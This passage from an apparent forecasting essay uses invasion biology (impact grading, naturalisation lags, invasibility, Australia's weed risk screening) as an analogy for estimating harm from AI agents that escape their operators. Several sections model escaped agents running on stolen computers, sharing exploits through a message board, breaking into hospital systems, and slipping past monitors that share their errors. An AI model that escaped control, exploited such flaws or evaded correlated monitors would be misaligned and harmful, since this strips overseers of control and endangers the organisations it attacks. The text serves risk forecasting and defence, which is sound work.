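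Whether the damage can be reversed also has to be judged separately from whether the agents can be shut down. Suppose a company stops every copy within an hour, but the agents have already erased the only records of who owns land in a district. The damage is Massive even though the escape was easy to end. Conversely, agents might run on stolen computers for years and never do more than slow them down.

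The scale differs from EICAT on deaths. Under EICAT, an alien cat that kills a few birds has only a Minor impact if the bird population stays the same size. Grading human deaths this way would be unacceptable, so on this scale a single death makes an incident Massive. The top level therefore ranges from one death to the end of civilisation, and anyone forecasting catastrophes would need to divide it further, for example by the number of deaths. The 2.2% to 7.6% for birds can't be used as an estimate for this level because those figures combine Major with Massive and exclude the deaths of individuals.

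Leaks of private information don't fit the scale well. If an agent publishes a million people's medical records, the hospital may carry on as before, so the incident could be graded as Minor even though nobody can make the records secret again. SEICAT, a companion to EICAT that Bacher and colleagues published in 2018, may be a better model for such cases. It grades alien species by whether people give up activities because of them. On a similar scale, it would count as harm if patients stopped seeing doctors for fear of another leak.

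An AI register that used this scale should keep a Data Deficient category for model versions that nobody has investigated. It should record the grade of every incident as well as the worst grade for each version. If it recorded only the worst grade, a version that caused a disaster in one of every ten million uses would get the same grade as a version that caused one in every ten uses.

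## Allowing for delay and for rising numbers of alien species

Every rate given so far reflects the status of the species when they were counted. Some species establish later, so a rate measured soon after introduction is too low. Suppose 30% of the plant species that gardeners bring to an island eventually grow wild, but none does so in its first 20 years. If gardeners brought 100 species a century ago and 900 more in the past ten years, a botanist counting today would find 30 wild species out of 1,000, or 3%, a tenth of the eventual rate.

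### The cultivated plants of Hawaii

*Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011) measured this effect in 7,866 ornamental species grown in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. Only 5.3% had naturalised, meaning established in the wild. But of the 815 species first collected there more than 80 years before 1999, 31% had naturalised. The chance of naturalising followed an S-shaped curve over time, so Schmidt and Drake suggest that 31% may be close to where it levels off.

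| Plants cultivated in Hawaii | Species | Naturalised | Weeds | Noxious (on the state's list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collected more than 80 years earlier | 815 | 253 (31%) | 90 (11%) | 22 (3%) |
| First collected later | About 2,700 | 122 (4.4%) | 42 (1.5%) | 13 (0.5%) |
| No date | About 4,400 | 45 (1%) | 9 (0.2%) | 4 (0.1%) |
| All | 7,866 | 420 (5.3%) | 141 (1.8%) | 39 (0.5%) |

The 31% is probably too high, because it leaves out species with no introduction date. These make up more than half of the total, and few of them had naturalised, perhaps because botanists are more likely to collect a plant once it grows wild. If the undated species have the same mix of ages as the dated ones, about 1,040 of them arrived more than 80 years earlier. Adding these to the 815 dated ones lowers the rate for old introductions to between 14% and 16%, still about three times the rate for all species.

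Plants introduced earlier may also differ from later ones in ways other than time since introduction. Schmidt and Drake acknowledge that the comparison assumes species from different periods are equally good at invading. But early settlers may have preferred hardy plants, and a species that has been on sale for a century has probably reached more gardens, which gives it higher propagule pressure as well as more time.

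Older and newer naturalised plants were about equally likely to be harmful. Of the older ones, 36% were weeds and 9% were noxious, compared with 34% and 11% of the newer ones. A forecaster who corrects for delay should mainly raise the establishment rate, because these data give no reason to raise the share of established plants that do harm.

### Why invasions are delayed

Exponential growth alone explains some of the delay. Pearson points out that it is easy to miss at first, because doubling a small number gives another small number. Ten plants that double in number every five years become 160 after 20 years and about 10 million after a century.

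Other populations really do stall. The Allee effect can hold them back, or they may need time to adapt to local conditions. A fig tree can't set seed until someone brings the wasp that pollinates it. Some plants may have arrived in the wrong place. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,711 cases of a plant species naturalised in one of nine regions, allowing for changes in how much botanists collected. It found a lag, a slow phase followed by faster expansion, in 35% of cases. The lags averaged about 40 years, and the longest was 320 years, for the sycamore maple in the United Kingdom.

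In 98% of the lagging species that could be tested, the plants occupied different climates after the lag than during it. That fits the idea that the lag lasted until the plants reached places that suited them better. But a plant that spreads widely will meet new climates whatever caused it to spread, so the pattern is weak evidence about the cause. The same species often had a lag in one region and none in another, which makes lags hard to predict from a species' traits. According to *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk*, biologists can't yet tell a harmless species from one that will later become invasive.

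Lags may also be shorter than historical records suggest. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* (Daehler, 2009) cites an estimate that trees in Europe took 170 years on average to escape from cultivation, and shrubs 131. That estimate compares old planting lists with published surveys of wild plants, which can be decades apart. Daehler used the records of a Hawaiian valley where a sugar planters' association began planting hundreds of species around 1920 and sent people to look for escaped seedlings. Of the 23 species that later became pests, the 21 woody ones took 14 years on average to start spreading, and the two herbs took five. None took longer than 22 years, although the records cover 89 years.

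This result is compatible with the slower pace in the statewide checklist, because Daehler looked only at pests, which people had planted next to half-wild vegetation, and dated the first seedlings rather than a lasting population. The result does suggest that the worst invaders start early, as Schmidt and Drake also suspected.

### Invasion debt

Ecologists call future invasions by already introduced species "invasion debt". If Hawaii's newer dated plants eventually naturalise at the 31% rate, about 700 more will do so even if nobody imports another species. At half that rate, about 300 more will.

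Duncan (2021), in *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations*, forecasts the delay before introduced plants naturalise with a hazard function, which gives the chance each year that a species naturalises if it has not already done so. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, about 10% of species naturalise within a decade and 63% within a century. Rising trade and gardening add species to the invasion debt, but Duncan argues that they also shorten the lags, and dates for plants introduced to Britain support this. The lags probably shorten because a plant grown in more gardens has more chances to escape each year.

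The debt continues after establishment, because a species takes time to reach everywhere it could live. Liu, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Regional invasion history and land use shape the prevalence of non-native species*, combined the dates when alien species were first seen in a region with surveys of birds, mammals and plants at thousands of sites. They estimated how long a species takes to reach half of the sites of a given kind. In farmland and towns, this took about 75 years for birds and 85 for plants. In natural habitats that people had never heavily altered, it took more than 205 years for birds and about 200 for plants.

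These times are probably somewhat too long. Surveyors visited each site in only one period, so a bird they found in 1990 might have lived there since 1950. Even so, alien species often seem to need more than a century to fill suitable habitats. The 121-year average that Liu and colleagues report is instead the average time between a species' first record in a region and the survey of a site.

The size of the correction therefore depends on the age of the data. Birds released in the nineteenth century have had ample time to establish, so their establishment rates need little adjustment. Rates for recently traded plants may need to be several times higher.

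### More alien species every year

To see whether invasions are slowing down, biologists use first records, the year someone first reported a species in a region. Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide*, compiled 45,813 first records of 16,926 established species in 282 countries, islands and other regions. First records averaged 7.7 a year between 1500 and 1800 and peaked at 585 in 1996. More than a third of all the records date from 1970 or later.

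Saturation would mean that new records become rarer as regions fill up or run out of species to import. Seebens and colleagues tested for this by fitting five curves to the records for each group, including one that levels off and one that rises and then falls. They used data only up to 2000, because new arrivals can take years to appear in publications. Records of insects, molluscs, algae and other groups that people mostly transport by accident fitted an exponential rise. Plant records rose steeply in the nineteenth century and then stayed high.

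Mammals and fishes were the exceptions, with new records falling after about 1950. Mammal records probably fell because there were fewer deliberate releases and stricter rules for farms. New Zealand was another exception, as its records of new plants dropped in the 1990s, around the time of a 1993 law that bans any species not on an approved list until it passes a risk assessment.

More searching probably explains part of the overall rise, but it can't easily explain why new records of mammals declined while those of insects increased. The trend for fishes is less clear. *A Global Account of Established Non‐Native Fish Species* also describes new records levelling off, but only 53% of its entries have dates. A larger update by Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Biological invasions: a global assessment*, finds that new records are still rising in every group except mammals.

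The update lists 37,591 established alien species, more than twice as many as in 2017. Most of the increase must come from combining more databases and including species without a dated first record, so it doesn't mean that the number of alien species doubled in eight years. Repeated surveys of one place are a better guide to growth. The Czech list of alien plants grew 14%, from 1,378 species in 2002 to 1,576 in 2022.

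Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues also cite a 2021 projection that the number of alien species per continent will rise by 36% on average by 2050 if current trends continue. The area of land suitable for them may grow much less. *The global geography of plant invasion risk* estimates that 33.9% of the world's land is suitable for at least a tenth of 9,701 naturalised plant species, and that this share will rise to only about 37% by the end of the century.

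### A higher count with a lower rate

None of these trends shows that a given introduction has become more likely to succeed, because first records leave out the introductions that failed. Suppose traders bring 100 new species to a country in 1950 and 1,000 in 2000, and 20 of the first group and 50 of the second eventually establish. The count has risen from 20 to 50, but the chance that a given species establishes has fallen from 20% to 5%.

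The closest evidence on this question comes from trade. Seebens and colleagues compared first records with the value of imports, using the curve

R = R_max × M / (K + M)

where R is the number of new records a year, M is the value of imports, R_max is the highest level that R can approach, and K is the value of imports at which R reaches half that level. If imports triple from K to 3K, new records rise from a half to three quarters of R_max. There are 50% more records, but only half as many per dollar of imports. Insects, algae and molluscs showed this kind of flattening, while plants, mammals, fishes and crustaceans didn't.

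Fewer records per dollar do not necessarily mean a lower chance of establishment. Later shipments may carry species that have already arrived, or inspectors may stop more species at the border.

Delay can also make a steady rate look like a falling one. Suppose that 20% of introduced species establish, but that each takes 50 years to do so. If 100 species arrived in 1950 and 1,000 arrived in 2000, dividing the 20 species that establish in 2000 by that year's arrivals gives a rate of only 2%. To avoid this error, a forecaster has to follow each year's introductions forward and count how many succeed. Growth in numbers can also mislead in the case of AI, where incidents could rise simply because companies run more agents, even if each agent becomes safer.

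### Measuring delay for AI

A lag of 14 or 80 years can't be applied directly to AI, because an agent doesn't have to grow for years before it can reproduce. The right measure of time depends on the cause of the delay.

If the delay comes from the slow start of exponential growth, it should be measured in doublings. A population that grows from ten to about 10 million doubles 20 times, which takes a century for the plants in the earlier example but 20 days for agents that double in number every day.

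For agents still under an operator's control, the delay may be a wait for a rare opportunity to escape. In that case, the number of copies multiplied by their running time is a better measure, much as more planting shortens the lag for a garden plant. A million copies accumulate as much running time in a day as one copy does in about 2,700 years. But the two aren't equivalent, because the million copies have the same flaws and all face the world as it is on that day.

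Calendar time matters when the delay depends on changes in the world. An escaped agent might fail today because no company will rent it computers without proof of identity, but succeed next year once a company is willing to. Similarly, the fig tree could not spread until its wasp arrived.

Model generations are less useful for measuring delay because, if each model version counts as a species, a new version is a new introduction rather than a later stage of an old one. Generations also make the Hawaiian comparison harder to copy. The oldest plants there were the best guide to the long-run rate, but the oldest AI versions are usually the least capable, so comparing old and new versions would mix the effect of time with the effect of capability.

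### Retiring a model after a few months

Retiring a version early leaves it less time to escape. If its chance of escape is 1% in each month of use, the total is about 6% over six months and 70% over ten years. The 6% would be correct for other versions used for six months, but much too low for one that stays in use. Statisticians would treat a version retired without escaping as a censored case, because nobody knows whether it would have escaped later.

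Retiring a version early may not reduce the overall risk if an equally risky version replaces it. Twenty successive versions that each run for six months also add up to ten years of use. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is again 70%. Replacement lowers the overall risk only if the monthly risk grows as a version ages, because each new version then starts at the low early level.

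A developer can retire only the copies it controls. When a nursery stops selling a plant, the plant stays in its customers' gardens, and people who have downloaded a model's weights can likewise keep running it. A forecaster should start from a long-run rate for such a model, such as the one for Hawaii's older plants. An early rate is more suitable for a version that runs for six months and only on the developer's servers. In Hawaii, the long-run rate was about three to six times the rate for all species, depending on how one treats the undated plants, but nobody has measured the equivalent ratio for AI.

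## Adjusting for the system that receives the newcomer

A plant that is harmless in one country can be a pest in another, even if people planted it in both at the same time and in equal numbers. Ecologists call a place's openness to newcomers its invasibility, as distinct from invasiveness, which is a property of the species. A worldwide rate averages over open and resistant places, so it may need correcting before anyone applies it to a particular place.

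The British ecologist Charles Elton proposed the best-known explanation in 1958, in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*. He argued that a community with many native species leaves less light, water and food unused, and is more likely to contain an enemy that attacks the newcomer. Ecologists now use the term biotic resistance for any reduction in a newcomer's success that the resident species cause. Elton also devoted a chapter to islands, and the biologist A. N. Cohen quotes his view that most invasions occur on farmland or other land that people have changed.

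### How strongly native species resist

Experiments support the basic idea for plants. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) pooled 240 experiments. Most compared alien plants grown with and without native competitors or enemies, and others compared communities with many and few native species. Alien plants did worse where they faced more resistance, by an average of 0.77 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the typical plant facing more resistance did worse than about 78% of those facing less. Competition from native plants had the strongest effect, followed by animals and diseases that attack leaves and stems. Soil organisms had no consistent effect.

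Competition reduced the growth of alien populations most and the survival of individual plants least. Native plants therefore seem better at slowing an invader than at keeping it out, although only eight of the studies measured population growth. Resistance was also weaker in longer experiments, so short ones may exaggerate it. Sheppard and colleagues set out to update an earlier review of 52 studies, which found that native species rarely suppressed invaders completely.

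The residents probably have to be there before the newcomer arrives. Sheppard and colleagues left out competition experiments in which the alien plants went in before the natives or at the same time. *Artificial light at night alters the relative dominance of invasive plants*, an experiment from October 2026 that planted both at the same time, reports no clear effect of the number of native species on the invaders.

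Support for Elton's idea that diverse ecosystems resist invaders better is much weaker outside experiments. In a 2012 review, Jeschke and colleagues found that only 29% of 129 tests supported it. But 57 of those tests compared the number of native species with the number of alien ones, which can give opposite answers depending on the size of the area. Only 14 measured the share of introduced species that established, which is what a forecaster most needs.

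### Small plots and large regions

Suppose one meadow in a cold region has 5 native plant species and 3 alien ones, and another has 10 native and 2 alien. In a warm, wet region, one meadow has 20 native species and 8 alien ones, and another has 25 native and 7 alien. Within each region, the meadow with more native species has fewer alien ones. But the warm region has more of both, so anyone comparing whole regions would conclude that native diversity attracts invaders.

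Ecologists call this the invasion paradox. *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions* gives the usual explanation. Over large areas, the climates, soils and varied habitats that support many native species also support many alien ones. These conditions vary less within a small plot, so competition is easier to detect there.

Even in small plots, places with more native species don't reliably have fewer alien ones. Guo (2022), in *Scale dependency in native–exotic richness relationships revisited*, revised a much-cited 2002 diagram using two decades of new data, and changed the small-scale relationship from "negative" to inconsistent or not significant. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because experimenters can keep conditions such as soil and shade the same, while neighbouring natural plots can differ in them. Native diversity probably hinders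 alien plants, but the effect is small enough for other differences between places to hide it.

### Ports and native trees

Resistance may affect how far an invasion goes more than whether it begins. *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions* (Delavaux, Crowther and colleagues, 2023), a forest study led by ETH Zurich, used records from 471,888 plots, of which 4.9% contained at least one alien tree species. The main analysis used about 17,700 of the plots, chosen to represent the world's biomes.

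Plots nearer to a shipping port were more likely to contain alien trees, and distance to a port mattered more than the diversity of the native trees. Among plots that already had alien trees, those with more diverse native trees were less heavily invaded, and distance to a port had no significant effect. The likely reason is that ports bring in more seeds and saplings, while a diverse forest leaves them less room to grow.

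Neither prediction is precise. Given one invaded and one uninvaded plot, the model would pick the invaded one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. Native diversity, climate, soil and human activity together explained only 7% to 14% of the variation in the alien share of trunk area. The models explained almost 70% of the variation in the alien share of species, but that share falls automatically as native species increase, since one alien species is 25% of four species and 5% of 20. Delavaux and colleagues argue that their statistical method deals with this problem, but trunk area is the safer measure.

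The forest data are also observational, so alien trees might have reduced native diversity instead of native diversity limiting alien trees. Using plots measured more than once, Delavaux and colleagues estimated that this could explain at most about a tenth of the apparent resistance.

### Islands

Islands usually have fewer native species than mainland areas of the same size, and often lack whole groups. *Effects of land-use change and related pressures on alien and native subsets* lists the expected results: more unused resources, fewer predators and diseases, and weaker competitors. Hawaii, for example, has no native spittlebugs, insects whose young hide in foam. Its native parasitic wasps therefore had no chance to evolve a way to get through the foam before an alien spittlebug appeared in Hawaiian pastures in 2016.

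Wright and Au found that only two of the eight most damaging insects detected in Hawaii since 2005 had acquired local parasitic wasps. This fits the theory, but Wright and Au chose the insects for the damage they caused, so an insect that local wasps had quickly suppressed would not be on the list.

#### Whether newcomers establish more easily

*Drivers of the relative richness of naturalized and invasive plant species* (Essl, Dawson and colleagues, 2019) compared islands with mainland regions around the world. The ratio of established alien plant species to native ones was about six times as high on islands as on mainlands, and 82 islands had more alien than native plant species.

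These ratios don't show that establishment is easier on islands. If an island and a mainland region each have 100 alien plant species, but the island has 200 native species and the mainland 1,200, the island's ratio is six times as high. People may also have brought more species to islands. *Eco-Defense against Invasions* reports that 71 insect species established on remote Gough Island in the South Atlantic over 233 recorded landings, or about one for every three landings. This isn't the share of introduced species that established, because one ship can carry many kinds of insect.

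A fairer test compares the same species in both settings. *Are islands more susceptible to be invaded than continents?* (2000) compared the outcomes for 43 bird species that people had released in both New Zealand and mainland Australia. Sixteen established in both places, 19 failed in both, five established only in New Zealand, and three established only in Australia. The establishment rates were therefore 49% in New Zealand and 44% in Australia, a difference of two species.

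Other work on birds also casts doubt on an island effect. Cassey (2003) found that the difference between islands and mainlands varied among bird families and regions, and that moves within one biogeographic region succeeded more often than those between regions. Blackburn and Duncan, in *Determinants of establishment success in introduced birds*, point out that successes are concentrated on islands and in the temperate zone, but that suitable physical conditions could explain this just as well as weak resistance.

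Jeschke and colleagues found that one of nine tests (11%) supported the idea that islands are more susceptible to invasion. Six of the nine tests were on birds, so the result is weak evidence about plants or insects.

#### Whether established newcomers do more harm

Pfadenhauer and Bradley found higher harm rates for plants on islands, up to 33% on tropical islands compared with as little as 7.2% on some mainlands, according to NE CASC. This is compatible with the bird results, because it concerns plants and covers only species that had already established. Species found on only one island are also more likely to go extinct, as some birds did after rats and cats arrived.

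But the island effect on harm doesn't appear in every group. In Clarke and McGeoch's data on alien insects, the share of impact studies that found harm to native populations was 34% on islands (53 of 154) and 34% on mainlands (130 of 384). These are shares of studies, not of species, and people may study an insect only once it looks dangerous, which would hide a real difference.

The data of Essl and colleagues even imply that a smaller share of established alien plants is harmful on islands than on mainlands. Relative to native species, islands had just over three times as many harmful alien plants as mainlands, but about six times as many established ones. The two averages cover different regions, though, and many small islands have no list of harmful plants. Pfadenhauer and Bradley measured the share directly, so their result should count for more.

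So there is little reason to raise the establishment rate for birds just because they are introduced to an island, but there is good reason to raise the harm rate for plants on tropical islands. Pfadenhauer and Bradley also found higher rates in the mainland tropics, where native species are plentiful, so having many native species does not guarantee that a region is safe.

### Disturbed land

Ploughing, logging and fire kill plants and free the light, water and nutrients they were using. A fast-growing newcomer can take these before the native plants recover. Liu and colleagues found that land use, like a region's history of invasions, affects how common alien species are in a place.

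It is hard to tell how much of the effect of land use is due to disturbance, because farmers and town-dwellers who disturb the land also bring in seeds, pets and garden plants. Disturbed places therefore usually receive more introductions. Essl and colleagues found that wealth, population density and the share of farmland accounted for about half of the explained variation in harmful alien plants, but these measures reflect trade and planting as well as disturbance. Jeschke and colleagues cite a separate review that found only weak support for the disturbance hypothesis in plants.

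The kind of disturbance matters too. In some North American grasslands, fire reduced invasion while heavier grazing increased it. One proposal is that a disturbance helps newcomers more the more it differs from those the native species are used to. A forecaster who has corrected for the number of releases should make at most a small further correction for disturbed land, to avoid counting human activity twice.

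### Monocultures

In a field planted with one variety of crop, a disease that can infect one plant can infect them all, and the next host is always close by. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) describes a large field trial in China's Yunnan province on rice blast, a fungal disease. When farmers grew susceptible varieties mixed with resistant ones, blast was 94% less severe on the susceptible varieties and their yield was 89% higher. Rice blast was already present in the region, so the trial concerns the spread of a disease, not the establishment of a new one.

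*Tree Diversity Limits the Impact of an Invasive Forest Pest*, a study of a chestnut pest, likewise concludes that mixed forests can suffer less damage, but that the kinds of trees and their arrangement matter more than the number of species. A second kind of tree helps only if it is less vulnerable to the pest or makes the vulnerable trees harder to reach.

### What corresponds to a vulnerable ecosystem for AI

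An escaped AI agent would enter a system of computers, the organisations that run them, and the people and programs that watch for intruders. The system's invasibility is how easily unauthorised agents could get in, keep running and do damage. The table compares the system's features with those of ecosystems.

| Ecosystem | AI counterpart | Basis for the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Many plants of one variety | Many organisations using the same software | Data on shared flaws and failures |
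| Residents with the same weakness | Many organisations relying on the same or similar AI models | Data on shared errors, mostly from test questions |
| Disturbed land | Systems with weak security or hurried changes | Suggestive |
| Missing predators and parasites | Few people or programs looking for rogue agents | Suggestive |
| Competition from native plants | Legitimate programs using up computing power | Suggestive, and probably weak |

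The last parallel is weak because programs rarely fill a computer the way plants fill a meadow. A machine can have spare capacity for most of the night, and its usual programs don't block a new one unless someone has designed them to.

#### Shared software

Computer scientists borrowed the idea of monoculture from farming. In 2003, the security researcher Daniel Geer and six co-authors argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft's software allowed a single flaw to threaten most of the world's computers at once. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. Computers running other operating systems didn't crash.

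Using different software seems to limit how many systems a single flaw affects. *OS diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia et al., 2011) examined about 15 years of recorded vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations of systems had few in common. But much software shares components, so two products with different names may still have the same flaw.

Uniformity also has an advantage in software that it lacks in a wheat field. One company can send a fix to every customer within hours, while 20 small suppliers may take months, and some may never send one. A single well-maintained product can therefore be harder to break into than a mixture of neglected ones.

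Agents can share the weaknesses they find, as the OpenAI agents in Crawley and Tanaka's account did through their message board. Once one agent discovered a flaw, the others could exploit it on any system that had it. This is a single case, but when agents share what they find, the number of organisations with the same flaw matters more than it would for an agent working alone.

#### Shared models

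These systems increasingly include AI models that write code, answer customers and watch for attacks. If different models make the same mistakes, using several of them gives less protection than it appears to.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compares the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four possible answers, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

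*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When one model graded another's answers, it tended to favour models similar to itself.

Suppose two monitoring programs each miss 10% of the attacks on a company. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second misses half of the attacks that the first misses, 5% get past both, even though each program still misses only 10%. The test results make such an overlap plausible, but they don't show how large it is, because answering exam questions is different from noticing an intruder. Some wrong answers are also tempting to almost anyone, including people, so the questions may explain part of the agreement.

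#### Weak security and few defenders

We can reasonably expect an agent to get into poorly protected computers more easily and to last longer where nobody is looking for it. Hawaii's missing wasps illustrate the second point, but we can't use them to estimate how much longer an agent would last, because wasps need many generations to adapt to a new host, if they ever do, while people can start hunting for a new kind of agent the day they learn of it.

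The number of security staff could also be a misleading measure of defence, because a company with more people looking for incidents tends to find more of them. A company with no security staff might report no rogue agents, just as an island that no biologist has visited might have no recorded invasive species.

### One introduction in two systems

Published rates for plants allow a rough calculation. Suppose an alien plant has a 20% chance of establishing in each of two places. In the more resistant place, 7.2% of established alien plants are harmful, so the plant has a 1.4% chance of establishing and becoming harmful. In the more vulnerable place, 33.8% are harmful, so the chance is 6.8%, almost five times as high.

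These shares are the lowest and highest among the well-studied environments, at about 0.4 and 2 times the 17% average for a country, so most places differ from that average by less. A forecaster who starts from the average could reasonably multiply it by a number between 0.4 and 2, depending on the place. A rate that already comes from a tropical island needs no correction.

No comparable rates exist for AI, so this example uses invented ones. An escaped agent tries to get into ten hospitals that share a monitoring service. In the resistant group, the hospitals are split evenly among five records systems, while in the vulnerable group all ten use the same one. Each records system has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can use. The monitoring service either stops the agent everywhere or misses it everywhere, and it misses the agent more often in the vulnerable group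 because there it runs on the same model as the agent.

| | Resistant group | Vulnerable group |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can enter at least one hospital | 41% | 10% |
| Agent can enter all ten | 0.001% | 10% |
| Monitoring misses the agent | 10% | 50% |
| At least one hospital suffers damage | 4.1% | 5% |
| All ten suffer damage | 0.0001% | 5% |

The chance of some damage is almost the same in both groups, because with five records systems the agent has five chances to find a flaw. The chance that all ten hospitals suffer damage is 50,000 times as high in the vulnerable group. Real records systems share some code, so their flaws are not fully independent and the true gap would be much smaller. Even so, correcting for the receiving system could barely change a forecast of how often agents do any damage but greatly change a forecast of how often they disable a whole service.

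## Adjusting for testing before release

Most of the species behind the rates given so far arrived without anyone first checking whether they were likely to do harm. AI developers usually test a model before releasing it, but governments also require tests for many alien plants and insects, so the difference is one of degree. The biological record helps show how much testing can lower the rate of harm.

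### How Australia screens plants

Until the late 1990s, Australia checked proposed plant imports against a list of prohibited species. It now bans every species that isn't on a permitted list. According to the Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment system*, Australia adds a new species to that list only if a formal assessment shows that it has a low potential to become a weed.

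For the assessment, assessors answer up to 49 questions about where the plant has already spread, its undesirable traits and its biology. Most answers add or subtract a point. Under the thresholds in the Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*, assessors accept a plant that scores below 1 and reject one that scores above 6. They also keep out plants that score from 1 to 6, unless further evaluation clears them.

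The scoring leans towards rejection. Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, points out that most proposed imports suit the Australian climate and that people spread them on purpose, which gives them five points. Viable seed adds a sixth. If a hypothetical garden vine gets a seventh for climbing, other answers must subtract seven points to bring its score down to zero. Having seeds that neither wind nor birds carry would subtract two.

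### How accurate the screening is

*Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that in tests across several regions, assessors using the system correctly rejected 90% of major invaders and correctly accepted 70% of non-invaders. The assessors could not decide on 27% of species at first, but a second set of questions cut this to 10%.

Keese, Robold and colleagues (2013), in *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops*, give higher figures of 99% for major invaders (326 of 330) and 90% for non-invasive species (382 of 423). These figures exclude species that needed further evaluation, which raises the percentages.

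Both sets of figures probably flatter the system. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, lists several flaws in how researchers test such screens:

- They often develop a screen on one set of species and then test it on part of the same set.
- The people answering the questions may already know which plants are weeds.
- They describe plants as they grow in the new country, away from their old pests and diseases, while a real assessor has to judge a plant from its native range.
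- Some of the "harmless" plants may be weeds that have not started to spread yet.

Results also vary with the kind of plant and with who decides what a weed is. Smith found that the system rejected 95% of the weeds among test species from the daisy family but accepted none of the few harmless species. Among legumes, it correctly identified only 40% of the weeds and 28% of the harmless plants. Published lists treated 134 of the test species as harmless, but a panel of weed experts disagreed about half of them.

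### What a test does to the rate

Suppose people propose 1,000 plant species for import, and 20 of them (2%) would become invaders. A test that catches 90% of invaders and passes 70% of harmless species would reject 18 of the 20 invaders and 294 of the 980 harmless species. Two of the 688 accepted species (0.3%) would be invaders, and 294 of the 312 rejected species (94%) would be harmless.

In general, the share of invaders among the species that pass is

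P(invader | passed) = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)c]

where b is the base rate, s is the share of invaders that the test catches, and c is the share of harmless species that it passes. When b is small, this is close to b × (1 − s)/c. For the Australian system, (1 − s)/c is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, so screening cuts the risk from an accepted plant about sevenfold whatever the exact base rate.

The share of rejected plants that are harmless depends much more on the base rate, which is poorly known. Smith thinks the base rate is most likely between 2% and 5.6% for deliberate imports to Australia. The table also includes two figures Smith cites from other researchers.

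| Base rate | What it describes | Invaders among accepted species | Harmless species among rejected ones | Harmless species rejected per invader rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | All plants imported to Australia | 0.03% | 99% | 145 |
| 2% | Deliberate imports, low estimate | 0.3% | 94% | 16 |
| 5.6% | Deliberate imports, high estimate | 0.8% | 85% | 6 |
| 13% | Pasture plants tried in northern Australia | 2.1% | 69% | 2 |

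These results assume that every invader the test fails to reject gets in. In practice, some would fall into the undecided group, which Australia keeps out for now. In Keese and colleagues' pooled data, assessors accepted only four major invaders, or 1.2% of the major invaders they reached a decision on. With a base rate of 2%, invaders would then make up about 0.03% of accepted plants instead of 0.3%. But the published tests are probably too favourable, so 0.3% is the safer figure.

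### When to ignore a rejection

If most of the plants a test rejects are harmless, an importer might reasonably ask why anyone should obey it. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune addressed this question in *When to ignore advice* (1999) using decision theory, which weighs the possible outcomes of a choice by their probability and value.

In Smith's thesis, the base rate is 2% and the test is right 85% of the time about both weeds and harmless plants. At those rates, assessors would reject 164 of 1,000 species, of which 17 would be weeds and 147 would be harmless. Rejecting all 164 is worthwhile only if the 17 weeds would have done more damage than the 147 harmless plants would have brought in benefits. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune therefore concluded that a country should ignore the predictions unless a weed does at least about eight times as much damage as the country loses by turning away a useful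 plant.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the value of harmless plants, and many are worth very little. Smith cites Lonsdale's study of 463 grasses and legumes introduced to northern Australia for pasture. Fewer than 1% became useful without also causing weed problems. If imports were generally like these, rejecting 147 harmless species would lose one or two useful ones. This estimate applies less well to garden plants, because a nursery can profit from a new flower that no farmer would want.

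Economists have since estimated what both kinds of error cost. *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006) reports that Keller, Lodge and Finnoff found a net economic benefit from the Australian programme, even using low estimates of the damage from invaders. The *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* paper cites savings of up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years. The University of Georgia's *Screening horticultural imports* describes a later model that weighs the probability that a plant becomes a weed against lost sales. The model's developers estimate that using it would bring a net benefit of at least $80,000 to $140,000 per species assessed.

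Another reply is that a simple verdict discards information, since a plant that scores 20 is more likely to be a weed than one that scores 7, but assessors reject both. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung therefore converted each score into a probability of weediness. They also confirmed that this probability is highly sensitive to the base rate, so the original problem remains for plants near the threshold.

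Philip Hulme's review *Weed risk assessment* (2012) sides with the critics. It argues that screens are usually too inaccurate given the low base rates, even after counting costs and benefits, and that refined versions may do no better than checking where a plant has already invaded and whether the climate suits it. It recommends putting more effort into early detection and control. Hulme later co-wrote *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management* with Gordon, Flory, Keller and 22 others. The two papers' positions are compatible if screening is one safeguard among several.

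The dispute is mostly irrelevant to a forecaster because it is about what to do with rejected plants. A forecast of harm is about the accepted plants, and even an imperfect test makes a large difference for those.

### Insects released to eat weeds

Researchers test insects more directly than they test plants. Before releasing an insect to control a weed, they run host-specificity tests, in which they offer the insect a range of other plants, especially close relatives of the weed, and record whether it feeds and breeds on them.

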